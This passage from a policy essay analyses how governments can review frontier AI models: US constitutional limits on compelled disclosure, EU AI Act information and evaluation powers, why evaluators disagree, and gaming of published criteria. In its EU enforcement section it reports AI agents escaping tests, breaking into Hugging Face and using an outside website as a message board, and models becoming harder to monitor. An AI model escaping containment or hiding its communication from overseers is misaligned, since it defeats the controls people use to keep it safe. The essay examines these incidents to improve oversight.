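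The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be more vulnerable, because the fines start as soon as a developer refuses. A company that spent a month arguing in court that a demand was too broad would risk at least $30 million. Congress could fix this fairly simply by requiring the Secretary to explain the purpose of each demand in writing, giving the developer perhaps ten working days to object to a judge with a security clearance, and letting no fine build up until the judge rules. The law could also require the developer to preserve its records in the meantime. The Court accepted in *Patel* that police could guard a hotel register while the owner waited for a hearing.

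Handing the job to private auditors, as the Great American draft does, wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules had encouraged them. The draft at least makes the Attorney General sue to collect a fine, so a judge would hear the developer before it had to pay. Going to court may also matter because a developer accused of lying to a regulator might claim a right to a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court ruled that people accused of securities fraud have that right when the government seeks civil penalties.

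### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel companies to speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require a business to include uncontroversial facts in its advertising if the requirement reasonably serves a purpose such as preventing deception and isn't too burdensome. The case was about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe litigation costs.

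This reasoning would probably allow a law to make developers publish facts such as a model's release date or its score on a standard test. The reasoning is harder to apply to a developer's opinion about how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the state was forcing the companies to take a position on controversial questions. An AI company could make a similar argument against publishing its assessments of catastrophic risk under SB 53.

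The state could reasonably argue that whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is a question of product safety, and much less a matter of political opinion than what counts as hate speech. But the answer is partly a matter of judgement, and some developers think the whole idea of catastrophic AI risk is political.

The safest design would separate what a reviewer sees from what the public sees. The developer would give the regulator its test results, methods and internal assessments in confidence, and would have to publish only facts. It could add its own interpretation but wouldn't have to adopt the government's. A compulsory label such as "catastrophic-risk model" would be legally risky. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), another appeals court struck down a rule that made companies state that their products had not been found free of "conflict" minerals. The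 public would learn less under this design, so critics of secret reviews would be less satisfied with it than evaluators would.

### Trade secrets

A thorough reviewer may want to see a developer's weights and training methods, which are its most valuable secrets. The main precedent, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), favors regulators more than one might expect. Monsanto had given the government health and safety data to get its pesticides approved, and objected when a law allowed officials to publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property and that the government may have to pay for taking them. But it found that Monsanto had a claim only for data submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality, because the company had submitted the rest knowing the risk.

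The government can therefore demand secrets as a condition of selling a dangerous product, and can publish some of them if it makes the rules clear beforehand. But this power has limits. Massachusetts tried to make tobacco companies disclose the ingredients of each brand and reserved the right to publish the lists. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled that this would take the companies' property without paying for it.

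The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Secretary demand a model's weights without promising to keep them secret. Developers would still have some protection, because other federal laws make it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets and exempt confidential business information from public records requests. But theft is a bigger worry than publication. If a foreign spy copied the weights from a government computer, compensating the developer wouldn't undo the theft.

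A better law would list what the reviewer may publish, restrict everything else to named staff and forbid them to share it with the developer's competitors. It would also make the reviewer use the least risky form of access it needs to answer its question, and request a copy of the weights only as a last resort. The law shouldn't go as far as the AI Security and Innovation Act, which protects developers' information so completely that a regulator couldn't act on it. That protection wouldn't have helped Anthropic in June, because it covers what developers and evaluators share with CAISI, and the warning about Fable went from Amazon to the White House.

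### Powers in the wrong hands

The hardest objection to draft around is that an administration could use the powers to hurt companies it dislikes. Without banning anything, an official could burden one company with legal bills and delays by demanding its records every month while leaving its rival alone. The Energy Secretary in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Attorney General in the Great American draft both serve at the president's pleasure. The danger is easy to imagine after June, when Transformer described the order against Anthropic as the outcome of a "war of influence" among people close to Trump.

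The problem also arises in the states. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA accused a former head of New York's Department of Financial Services of using her power over insurers to make them drop it as a customer. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. The same department will enforce the RAISE Act. The case shows that courts will sometimes step in, but also that suing has limits, since an appeals court later decided that the official was immune from damages.

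Supporters of a statute can reply that the government already has powers like these and has used them with very little procedure. Congress largely exempted export controls from the law that usually lets companies challenge agency decisions in court, so Anthropic would have struggled to get a judge to review the June order. A statute could require the same triggers for every developer, written reasons and a quick appeal. A company that got ten times as many demands as its rivals could then show a judge the figures. Transformer also argues that writing CAISI into law would help protect it from political influence. The Great American draft would let state attorneys general receive the audit reports and sue if the federal government doesn't. That would make it harder for a president to protect a friendly company, but it would also give dozens more officials a power they could use to pursue a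 grudge.

The reply works only if the new law replaces or restricts the old powers. The review provisions in the three federal texts don't change export controls. A developer could therefore hand over everything, pass its audit and still get a letter from the Commerce Department on launch day, which would leave it worse off than before. To prevent that, Congress would have to bar officials from using other powers against a model that had passed its review unless they had new evidence. It would also have to make them justify the decision to a judge within a few days. An administration would probably resist such a clause because it won't want to lose time in court during a real emergency. But the clause would let officials act first and explain afterwards, which is more or less what they said they needed to do in June.

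## How the European Union's information and evaluation powers work

The European Union's AI Act already binds both AI developers and their reviewer. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to Wilson Sonsini.

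The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. A developer can therefore usually work out whether the strict rules cover its model, which it can't do with the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409. Working this out is harder when, for example, a company has modified someone else's model. Companies say such distinctions are difficult to interpret, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

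In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus, a law that mainly postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI. The European Commission's *Article 91* page, on requests for information, and its *Article 92* page, on evaluations, mark no changes in the consolidated text of 27 July.

A case against a developer can go through five steps, although the Commission can skip some of them:

| Step | What the developer can foresee | What the Commission or AI Office decides |
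|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | The possible grounds, and a decision within two weeks of a complete alert | Whether to act on the alert or close it |
| Request for information (Article 91) | A letter stating the legal basis, purpose, information wanted, deadline and possible fines | When to ask, how much to ask for, how long to allow and whether to talk first |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Written reasons, the type of access and the deadline for providing it | Which tests to run, what result is worrying and when to stop |
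| Measures (Article 93) | The types of measure, and normally a chance to comment first (Article 94) | Which measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine (Article 101) | The maximum, and at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings | Whether to impose a fine, and how much |

### From an alert to an evaluation

Suppose that Tern, the imaginary model that finds flaws in software, is on sale in the EU, and a researcher shows that it can break into hospital networks. The Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send the AI Office an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025)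 requires a majority of the panel's members to support an alert, which is 31 votes on a full panel.

Neither text requires anyone to tell Tern's developer about the alert. The AI Office can also act without an alert. Employees can report their company anonymously through an online tool, and businesses that build products on a model can complain about its developer, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

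The AI Office would probably talk to the developer first. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the European Commission, describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first tool of choice, but the developer has no right to one. A formal request can cover the documents the Act requires developers to keep, plus anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. Tern's developer can therefore prepare much of its answer in advance, but Article 91 sets no minimum time for replying.

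Suppose the developer reports in a summary that Tern rarely gets into well-defended networks, but doesn't explain what tools the testers gave it or how many attempts it had. The AI Office can evaluate Tern itself if the answer is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

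Article 92 mentions access through a software interface and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out detailed rules for this access. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and alter the model's state while it runs. It may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It can set minimum connection speeds and require the developer to turn off logging that could record the tests.

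These rules address many of the evaluators' complaints. Developers may not impose technical limits that materially impede an evaluation, so a daily cap shared by several testers could well be illegal. The rules also give developers some protection by requiring that the access suit the purpose of the evaluation. If the AI Office only wanted to know whether ordinary users could get past Tern's safeguards, the developer could reasonably object to handing over the weights.

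In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for strict AI rules, Uuk (2026) welcomed the draft for providing "much-needed legal certainty". That is fair about the procedure, but neither Article 92 nor the detailed rules set a pass mark or a deadline for finishing an evaluation.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can also raise concerns about the experts. Reviewing contracts is a sensible precaution, but the most experienced evaluators, such as METR, often work under agreements with developers. These agreements don't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission will have to weigh independence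 against experience.

### Orders, emergency bans and fines

If the evaluation confirms the danger, the Commission can use Article 93 to ask a developer to comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. The Act calls these requests, but a developer that refuses one can be fined. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article doesn't attach that condition to the harsher measure of taking a model off the market.

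Tern's developer could try to settle by offering, for example, to limit the hacking features to customers it has vetted. The Commission can make such promises binding and declare that no further action is needed, much as it does in competition cases (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

Article 94 gives developers procedural rights that the EU wrote for sellers of ordinary products in 2019, as the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains. Under those product rules, an authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company how to challenge it. The authority must normally give the company at least 10 working days to comment before it decides, but in an emergency it can act first and hear the company afterwards.

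The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if the situation is urgent, with a risk of serious damage, and it has made a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. The detailed rules set no maximum length for such an order. Something like the Fable episode could therefore happen in Europe, but the Commission would have to identify a likely breach of the Act. A newly discovered jailbreak might not count as a breach if the developer had done everything the Act required.

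The maximum fine is €15 million for a company with a worldwide turnover of up to €500 million, and 3 per cent of turnover for a larger one. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or obstructing an evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A developer could therefore be fined as much for hiding a bad test result as for the fault the test found.

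Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer can then ask to see the case file and submit up to 50 pages of observations, plus evidence. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each formal step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and a court challenge suspends it.

### Who sees the developer's secrets

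The Commission's outside experts must keep a developer's information confidential, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. The scientific panel has narrower access. At least a third of its members must support a request for a developer's documents, and the AI Office can refuse the request. If the panel receives the documents, only its rapporteur for the task and the contributors (normally two) can read them.

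The Commission can disclose information that a developer calls secret if it thinks the information isn't secret or that there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. The developer first gets a week to object. If the developer objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision and must then wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

Developers have more reason to worry about cases against their rivals. If the Commission uses Tern's test records as evidence against a competitor, the competitor's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read those records in full, but can't show them to their client. A lawyer or expert who goes to work for a company in the same market within three years of the investigation's end must tell the Commission. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, but a developer that volunteers its records for a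 case against a rival agrees in advance that others may see them, which could make some developers less forthcoming.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of getting its powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues. The other went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

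Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title may have confused some recipients because, according to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request under the Act's separate rules for AI systems (products built on models). But Article 91 requires the developer of a model to supply what the Commission asks for.

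By September the Commission was speaking more sharply. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a spokesman who told developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. A few days earlier, the Commission had confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used an outside website as a message board. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the spokesman wouldn't say when the report had arrived. Meanwhile, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. It is separate from the AI Office, so these tests weren't necessarily a use of Article 92.

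On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). It had the replies by 24 November (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*).

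In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. No panel alert, Article 92 evaluation, order or fine was public by then.

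### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The two companies may have a good defence, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts therefore doubt the Act covers the summer's break-ins. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's reply that the rules don't apply during testing but start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

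Under that interpretation, a developer couldn't tell beforehand whether the Act covered a test, because coverage would depend on whether the model escaped. The AI Office might be unable to ask about a badly isolated test until the isolation had failed.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess the dangers of developing them as well as selling them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But OpenAI could answer that the main model in the Hugging Face case was a prototype it never meant to sell, and a court may have to decide.

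Timing is also a problem with ordinary releases. Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to giving the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on the market, but the Act doesn't make them wait for approval. Developers must notify the AI Office about the most advanced models earlier, during development, and the Office can ask questions in informal talks. But if it first learns of a problem from the final report, customers may already be using the model.

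### Whose standard does the AI Office enforce?

The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory looked early and couldn't find anyone suitable. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing but doesn't specify that outsiders must do it, though Virkkunen described using outside experts as a duty under the Act itself. A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it can comply in another way. In May, Christoph named Meta as the most prominent non-signatory.

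Companies have a reason to sign. According to Christoph, the Commission promises in its guidelines to trust signatories more, while other developers can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail. A developer can therefore roughly predict how signing will affect the scrutiny it gets, even if it can't predict the result of an evaluation.

The Code is much vaguer about what counts as a good evaluation or an acceptable risk. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that the Code leaves many of these judgements to developers. She gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained to refuse dangerous requests. In some tests of Astra's abilities, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks. This choice was cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it. Another developer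 could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for an equally capable model.

A model that completes 30 out of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 20 and refuses 50 would score 80 per cent if refusals count as completions and 30 per cent if they count as failures. The AI Office could ask both developers how they handled refusals, but it would first have to think of the question. Martino Lena wants it to publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices, so that they have to explain each one. Her proposal would make the reports easier to compare without setting a standard.

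The vagueness doesn't necessarily help developers either. A developer can set and justify its own threshold for unacceptable risk, but it can't be sure the AI Office will accept the justification. It knows the procedure far better than Anthropic did in June, but may not know much more about what would satisfy the reviewer.

### Few staff, and documents from the developer

The AI Office needs people who can tell when an answer is incomplete. Christoph wrote in May that the office's unit for models with systemic risk was small and that few outside evaluators were qualified to assess frontier models. He cited a report by Pour Demain, a policy group, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI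 Act transparency rules*. The scientific panel adds expertise, but its members are paid for particular tasks and aren't full-time inspectors.

The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office more products to supervise. According to a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission should provide enough permanent, expert staff, but the normal budget process sets the amount of funding.

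So far the AI Office's formal requests have relied on what developers write about themselves. Uuk reported that in November several policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent EU leaders an open letter. The signatories wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations.

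The threat of a fine may discourage lying, but it can't make a company report something it doesn't know. Virkkunen told ECO that developers were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. An evaluation under Article 92 could reveal a model's capabilities but wouldn't necessarily uncover what its agents did last summer. To find that out, investigators would need the company's logs and probably its staff. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading labs, according to Martino Lena.

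The AI Office already has some of these powers for products. When it investigates an AI system that a developer has built on its own model, it can inspect the company's premises and interview people there, according to Mondaq. Articles 91 and 92 mention neither power for the model itself. If OpenAI's internal prototype doesn't count as a product, the AI Office may have to rely mostly on written requests to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

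## Whether competent evaluators reach the same results

Several public bodies can test the same model. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through a US government review, and AISI and the EU's cybersecurity agency also tested it. Honest, skilled evaluators can get different results by chance. They may also have elicited the model's abilities differently, tested different versions of it, or disagreed about what a score means. So a developer that gets a clean result from one body and a warning from another might be wrong to suspect politics or incompetence.

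### Chance

Suppose a reviewer treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least 50 per cent of a certain kind of hacking task, and the model's true success rate is 48 per cent. If an evaluator tests it on 100 of these tasks, the number it solves will vary around 48 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.48 × 0.52), or about 5, so it will reach 50 or more about 38 per cent of the time. If two evaluators each run their own 100 tasks, the chance that their results fall on opposite sides of the limit is 2 × 0.38 × 0.62, or about 47 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if they tossed coins.

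Adding tasks reduces disagreement only slowly. With 1,000 tasks each, the two evaluators would still disagree about 19 per cent of the time. Chance disagreements are much less likely for a model that is further from the limit. If its true rate were 40 per cent, evaluators using 100 tasks each would disagree only about 5 per cent of the time.

Two evaluators who give a model the same tasks can still get different results by chance, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which two models made ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks. One model got mixed results on 49 per cent of the tasks and the other on 57 per cent. If an evaluator had run each task only once, the results for about half the tasks would have depended partly on chance.

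### Differences in elicitation

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Its results show how much the same model's score can change with the setup, although the games don't measure danger. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent in November 2026 with the standard setup and 100 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

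The standard setup keeps only the notes the model selects, while the adapted one also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the standard setup, the previous model scored 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum. It scored over 98 per cent at both levels with the adapted setup. A reviewer applying a 50 per cent limit could therefore have placed that model above or below it without making a mistake, depending on the setup and effort level used.

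Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the higher score to the setup. That is a reasonable objection when ranking models, since a common setup tests them all under the same conditions. In a safety review, the higher score is usually more relevant because an attacker will use the best setup they can get.

Government evaluators have run into the same problem. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public question sets. They belonged to an international network of government testing bodies that wanted to compare methods, and the model itself was of little interest. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores:

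| Institute | School maths problems (%) | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The Singaporean team's first maths score for the model was 6.5 points lower than the American team's. The teams compared their code and transcripts and traced the differences to how they extracted the model's final answers and how much text they let it write while reasoning.

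The gap on the reading test came from differences in method, not a mistake. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompts, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. The British and American scores were 9.4 points apart, although each team reported a margin of error of less than half a point. Those margins seem to cover only random variation, so anyone who took them as the full uncertainty would conclude that the two teams had tested different models.

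Small differences don't always matter this much. In the network's third exercise, which Seah and colleagues describe, AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking tasks and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) to 5 million, produced almost no extra successes. Making the models' word choices more random worsened one model's results but not the other's. The choice of task set mattered most. In one group of runs, the better model solved about 68 per cent of one task set and 11 per cent of the other. But neither model was very capable, and Seah and colleagues warn that a low text limit might hold back a stronger one.

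The exercise also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task gave a file the wrong name, which caused 4 out of 10 attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the models couldn't reach from the test environment, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search showed signs of such problems in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. An evaluator who fixed the environment first would probably have reported higher scores for both models.

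Elicitation can make a score too high as well as too low. If an evaluator improves its prompts on the same tasks it later uses for the test, the model may score higher than it would on new tasks. The AI Security Institute therefore keeps the tasks it uses to improve prompts separate from those it uses for the test.

### Different versions of the model

Anyone can download Llama, so the three institutes in the 2024 exercise could check that they were all using the same model. Even so, the network listed the model's version, the hardware and the degree of quantization (compressing the weights to save memory) among the things that might change a result.

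With a closed model, each evaluator tests whatever the developer gives it. If AISI had reported on the early version of Mythos Preview and another institute on the more capable final version, their reports could have conflicted even though both were accurate.

Removing the safeguards can make an even bigger difference. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, suggest that evaluators checking for misuse may need more access than the public has, including access to a version of the model without safety training. If skilled testers can't misuse the model even with that access, ordinary users probably can't either.

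This kind of disagreement is often the easiest to clear up. Each report would have to state which version the evaluator tested, when, and with which safeguards, and the developer would have to confirm these details. Many apparent contradictions would then turn out to be differences in what the evaluators tested.

### Disagreement about what a result means

Two evaluators can read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model did anything wrong. The network's second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. In the third, Singapore led tests of whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information, in English and eight other languages. People and two AI judges marked each transcript as a pass or a fail. The AI judges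 disagreed with the people in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

Some of these disagreements were errors by the AI judges. One judge noted that an agent had started on a harmful task, then classified the result as an outright refusal. But the human annotators also disagreed with each other. They weren't sure, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. The final report gives two figures for one model's pass rate in English, 60 per cent in France's section and 57.1 per cent in Canada's. Annotators could mark a case as impossible to assess, so the two institutes may have counted those cases differently.

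Experts disagree even more when the question is less concrete. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. They agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time before the discussions and 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement reached 68 per cent only for judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about after the discussion.

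Baig and colleagues then built a test from 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would match those preferences only 77 per cent of the time, even with the close calls left out. The figure doesn't carry over directly to safety reviews, because judging a research proposal is probably more a matter of taste than judging a dangerous ability. But deciding whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a weapon also takes judgement, and reviewers can't leave out the hard cases. The dispute over whether the Fable 5 bypass was an emergency or routine defensive work was partly a difference in judgement of this kind.

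AI judges cannot yet settle such questions. The best model in the study, Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences 60 per cent of the time. Some models' stated probabilities changed by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals.

Anthropic had set itself a limit at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said its models hadn't reached that point. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The central estimate was almost exactly at the limit and the range extended to both sides of it, so deciding whether Anthropic had reached the limit required judgement.

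Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the limit already, according to a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's statement was two months older than METR's estimate, so both could be right. The result also depends on what the limit counts. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. If that means 80 per cent of the extra progress, AI alone made research about 1.8 times as fast, just under the limit.

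More data might not have settled the question. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually deep access but still found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations".

### Why measurement is getting harder

Evaluators will probably find it harder to agree as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Most of the tasks behind METR's original measurements took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks in a test, the test can no longer measure how much more the model could do.

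Harder tasks are expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Realistic hacking tests can cost even more. The head of one evaluation company told Axios that a harder version of a popular test would need secret software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. At those prices, 100 tasks would cost between $5 million and $10 million. Evaluators will be tempted to use fewer tasks, which would make their results depend more on chance.

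The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. METR's trend is therefore much more reliable than its score for any one model, but safety reviews have to make decisions about individual models.

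Tasks with checkable answers also leave out a lot of real work. METR has added some tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests cover important work, but a person has to decide what counts as useful or well argued, and another evaluator might decide differently.

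The choice of tasks can greatly change the answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46 per cent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's highest figure for the length of task that a model completes about half the time was 27 hours. The models and tasks were different, so both figures could be right. But if a rule referred only to the length of research task that a model can complete half the time, two competent evaluators might give answers that differ by a factor of roughly ten.

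### What would bring results closer together

A shared protocol would probably have removed most of the gap in the 2024 reading test. The network discussed having evaluators register their methods before testing and agree on how to report negative results. But identical settings aren't always fair, because a setting that suits one model may make another perform worse. Seah and colleagues recommend a quick trial on a few tasks to find the best settings for each model. A protocol could therefore standardise how evaluators search for settings and how long they spend searching, instead of fixing the settings.

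Evaluators who share code also share its bugs. If all three institutes had used Singapore's original code for the maths problems, they would probably have agreed on a score of about 90 per cent and had no reason to look for a fault. It is worth having at least one evaluator build its test independently, even if that produces more disagreements to sort out.

Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but only up to a point. In the third exercise, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off. After that, evaluators would do better to spend their money on more tasks than on more attempts. They could also state their uncertainty more honestly by reporting results from several reasonable methods. For the 2024 reading test, a range of 73 to 83 would have been more informative than 82.7 ± 0.3.

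A reviewer could also replace the limit with a band. Suppose a score below 40 per cent counts as under the limit, 60 per cent or more counts as over it, and anything in between leads to more testing. If the model's true rate is 48 per cent and two evaluators run 100 tasks each, they will reach opposite conclusions only about once in a thousand times. If the true rate is 40 per cent, at the edge of the band, they would still disagree about half the time. But they would disagree about whether to do more testing, which matters much less to a developer than whether it can sell the model. Borderline models would take longer to review, however.

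None of this would show evaluators how much of a model's ability they had failed to draw out. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their safety claims, including the assumption that testers drew out enough ability, and to have outside experts check them. They want development halted if the justifications are inadequate, though they think many of these assumptions can't be justified well at present. The lists would at least help evaluators see where they disagree.

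Evaluators would still disagree about where to put the limit or the band. The right place depends partly on how bad it would be to miss a dangerous model compared with delaying a safe one, and people with identical data can reasonably weigh those mistakes differently. A government could choose one answer and make every evaluator use it. Results would then be more consistent, but if the government chose badly, every evaluator would make the same mistake.

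## Whether published criteria help developers comply or help them game the tests

A government that sets one limit for every evaluator must also decide how much to tell developers about it. Officials worry that a developer who knows the test will prepare for it. That preparation can make the model safer, which is compliance, or only improve the test result, which is gaming.

Much of the dispute over secrecy treats "the test" as a single thing to publish or hide. Take Tern again, the imaginary model that is good at finding flaws in software:

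| What the reviewer could publish | Example | How it helps a developer comply | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | With its safeguards on, Tern must not enable a novice to break into a well-maintained company network | It can plan its safeguards and test them before launch | Argue about who counts as a novice |
| Scoring method | The reviewer tries each attack ten times, and one success counts as a breach | It can work out its own result in advance | Look for dangers that the method measures badly |
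| Test items | The 50 attacks the reviewer will try | It can fix 50 known faults | Block those 50 attacks and nothing similar |

Criteria are the safest part of a review to publish, because the simplest way to meet a good criterion is to do what it requires. A developer that deliberately stays just below a well-chosen limit has complied. Gaming is a problem when the criterion measures the danger poorly, as a limit on training compute can. Keeping such a limit secret might make it harder to dodge, but would not make it a better measure of the danger.

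### When a surprise test works better

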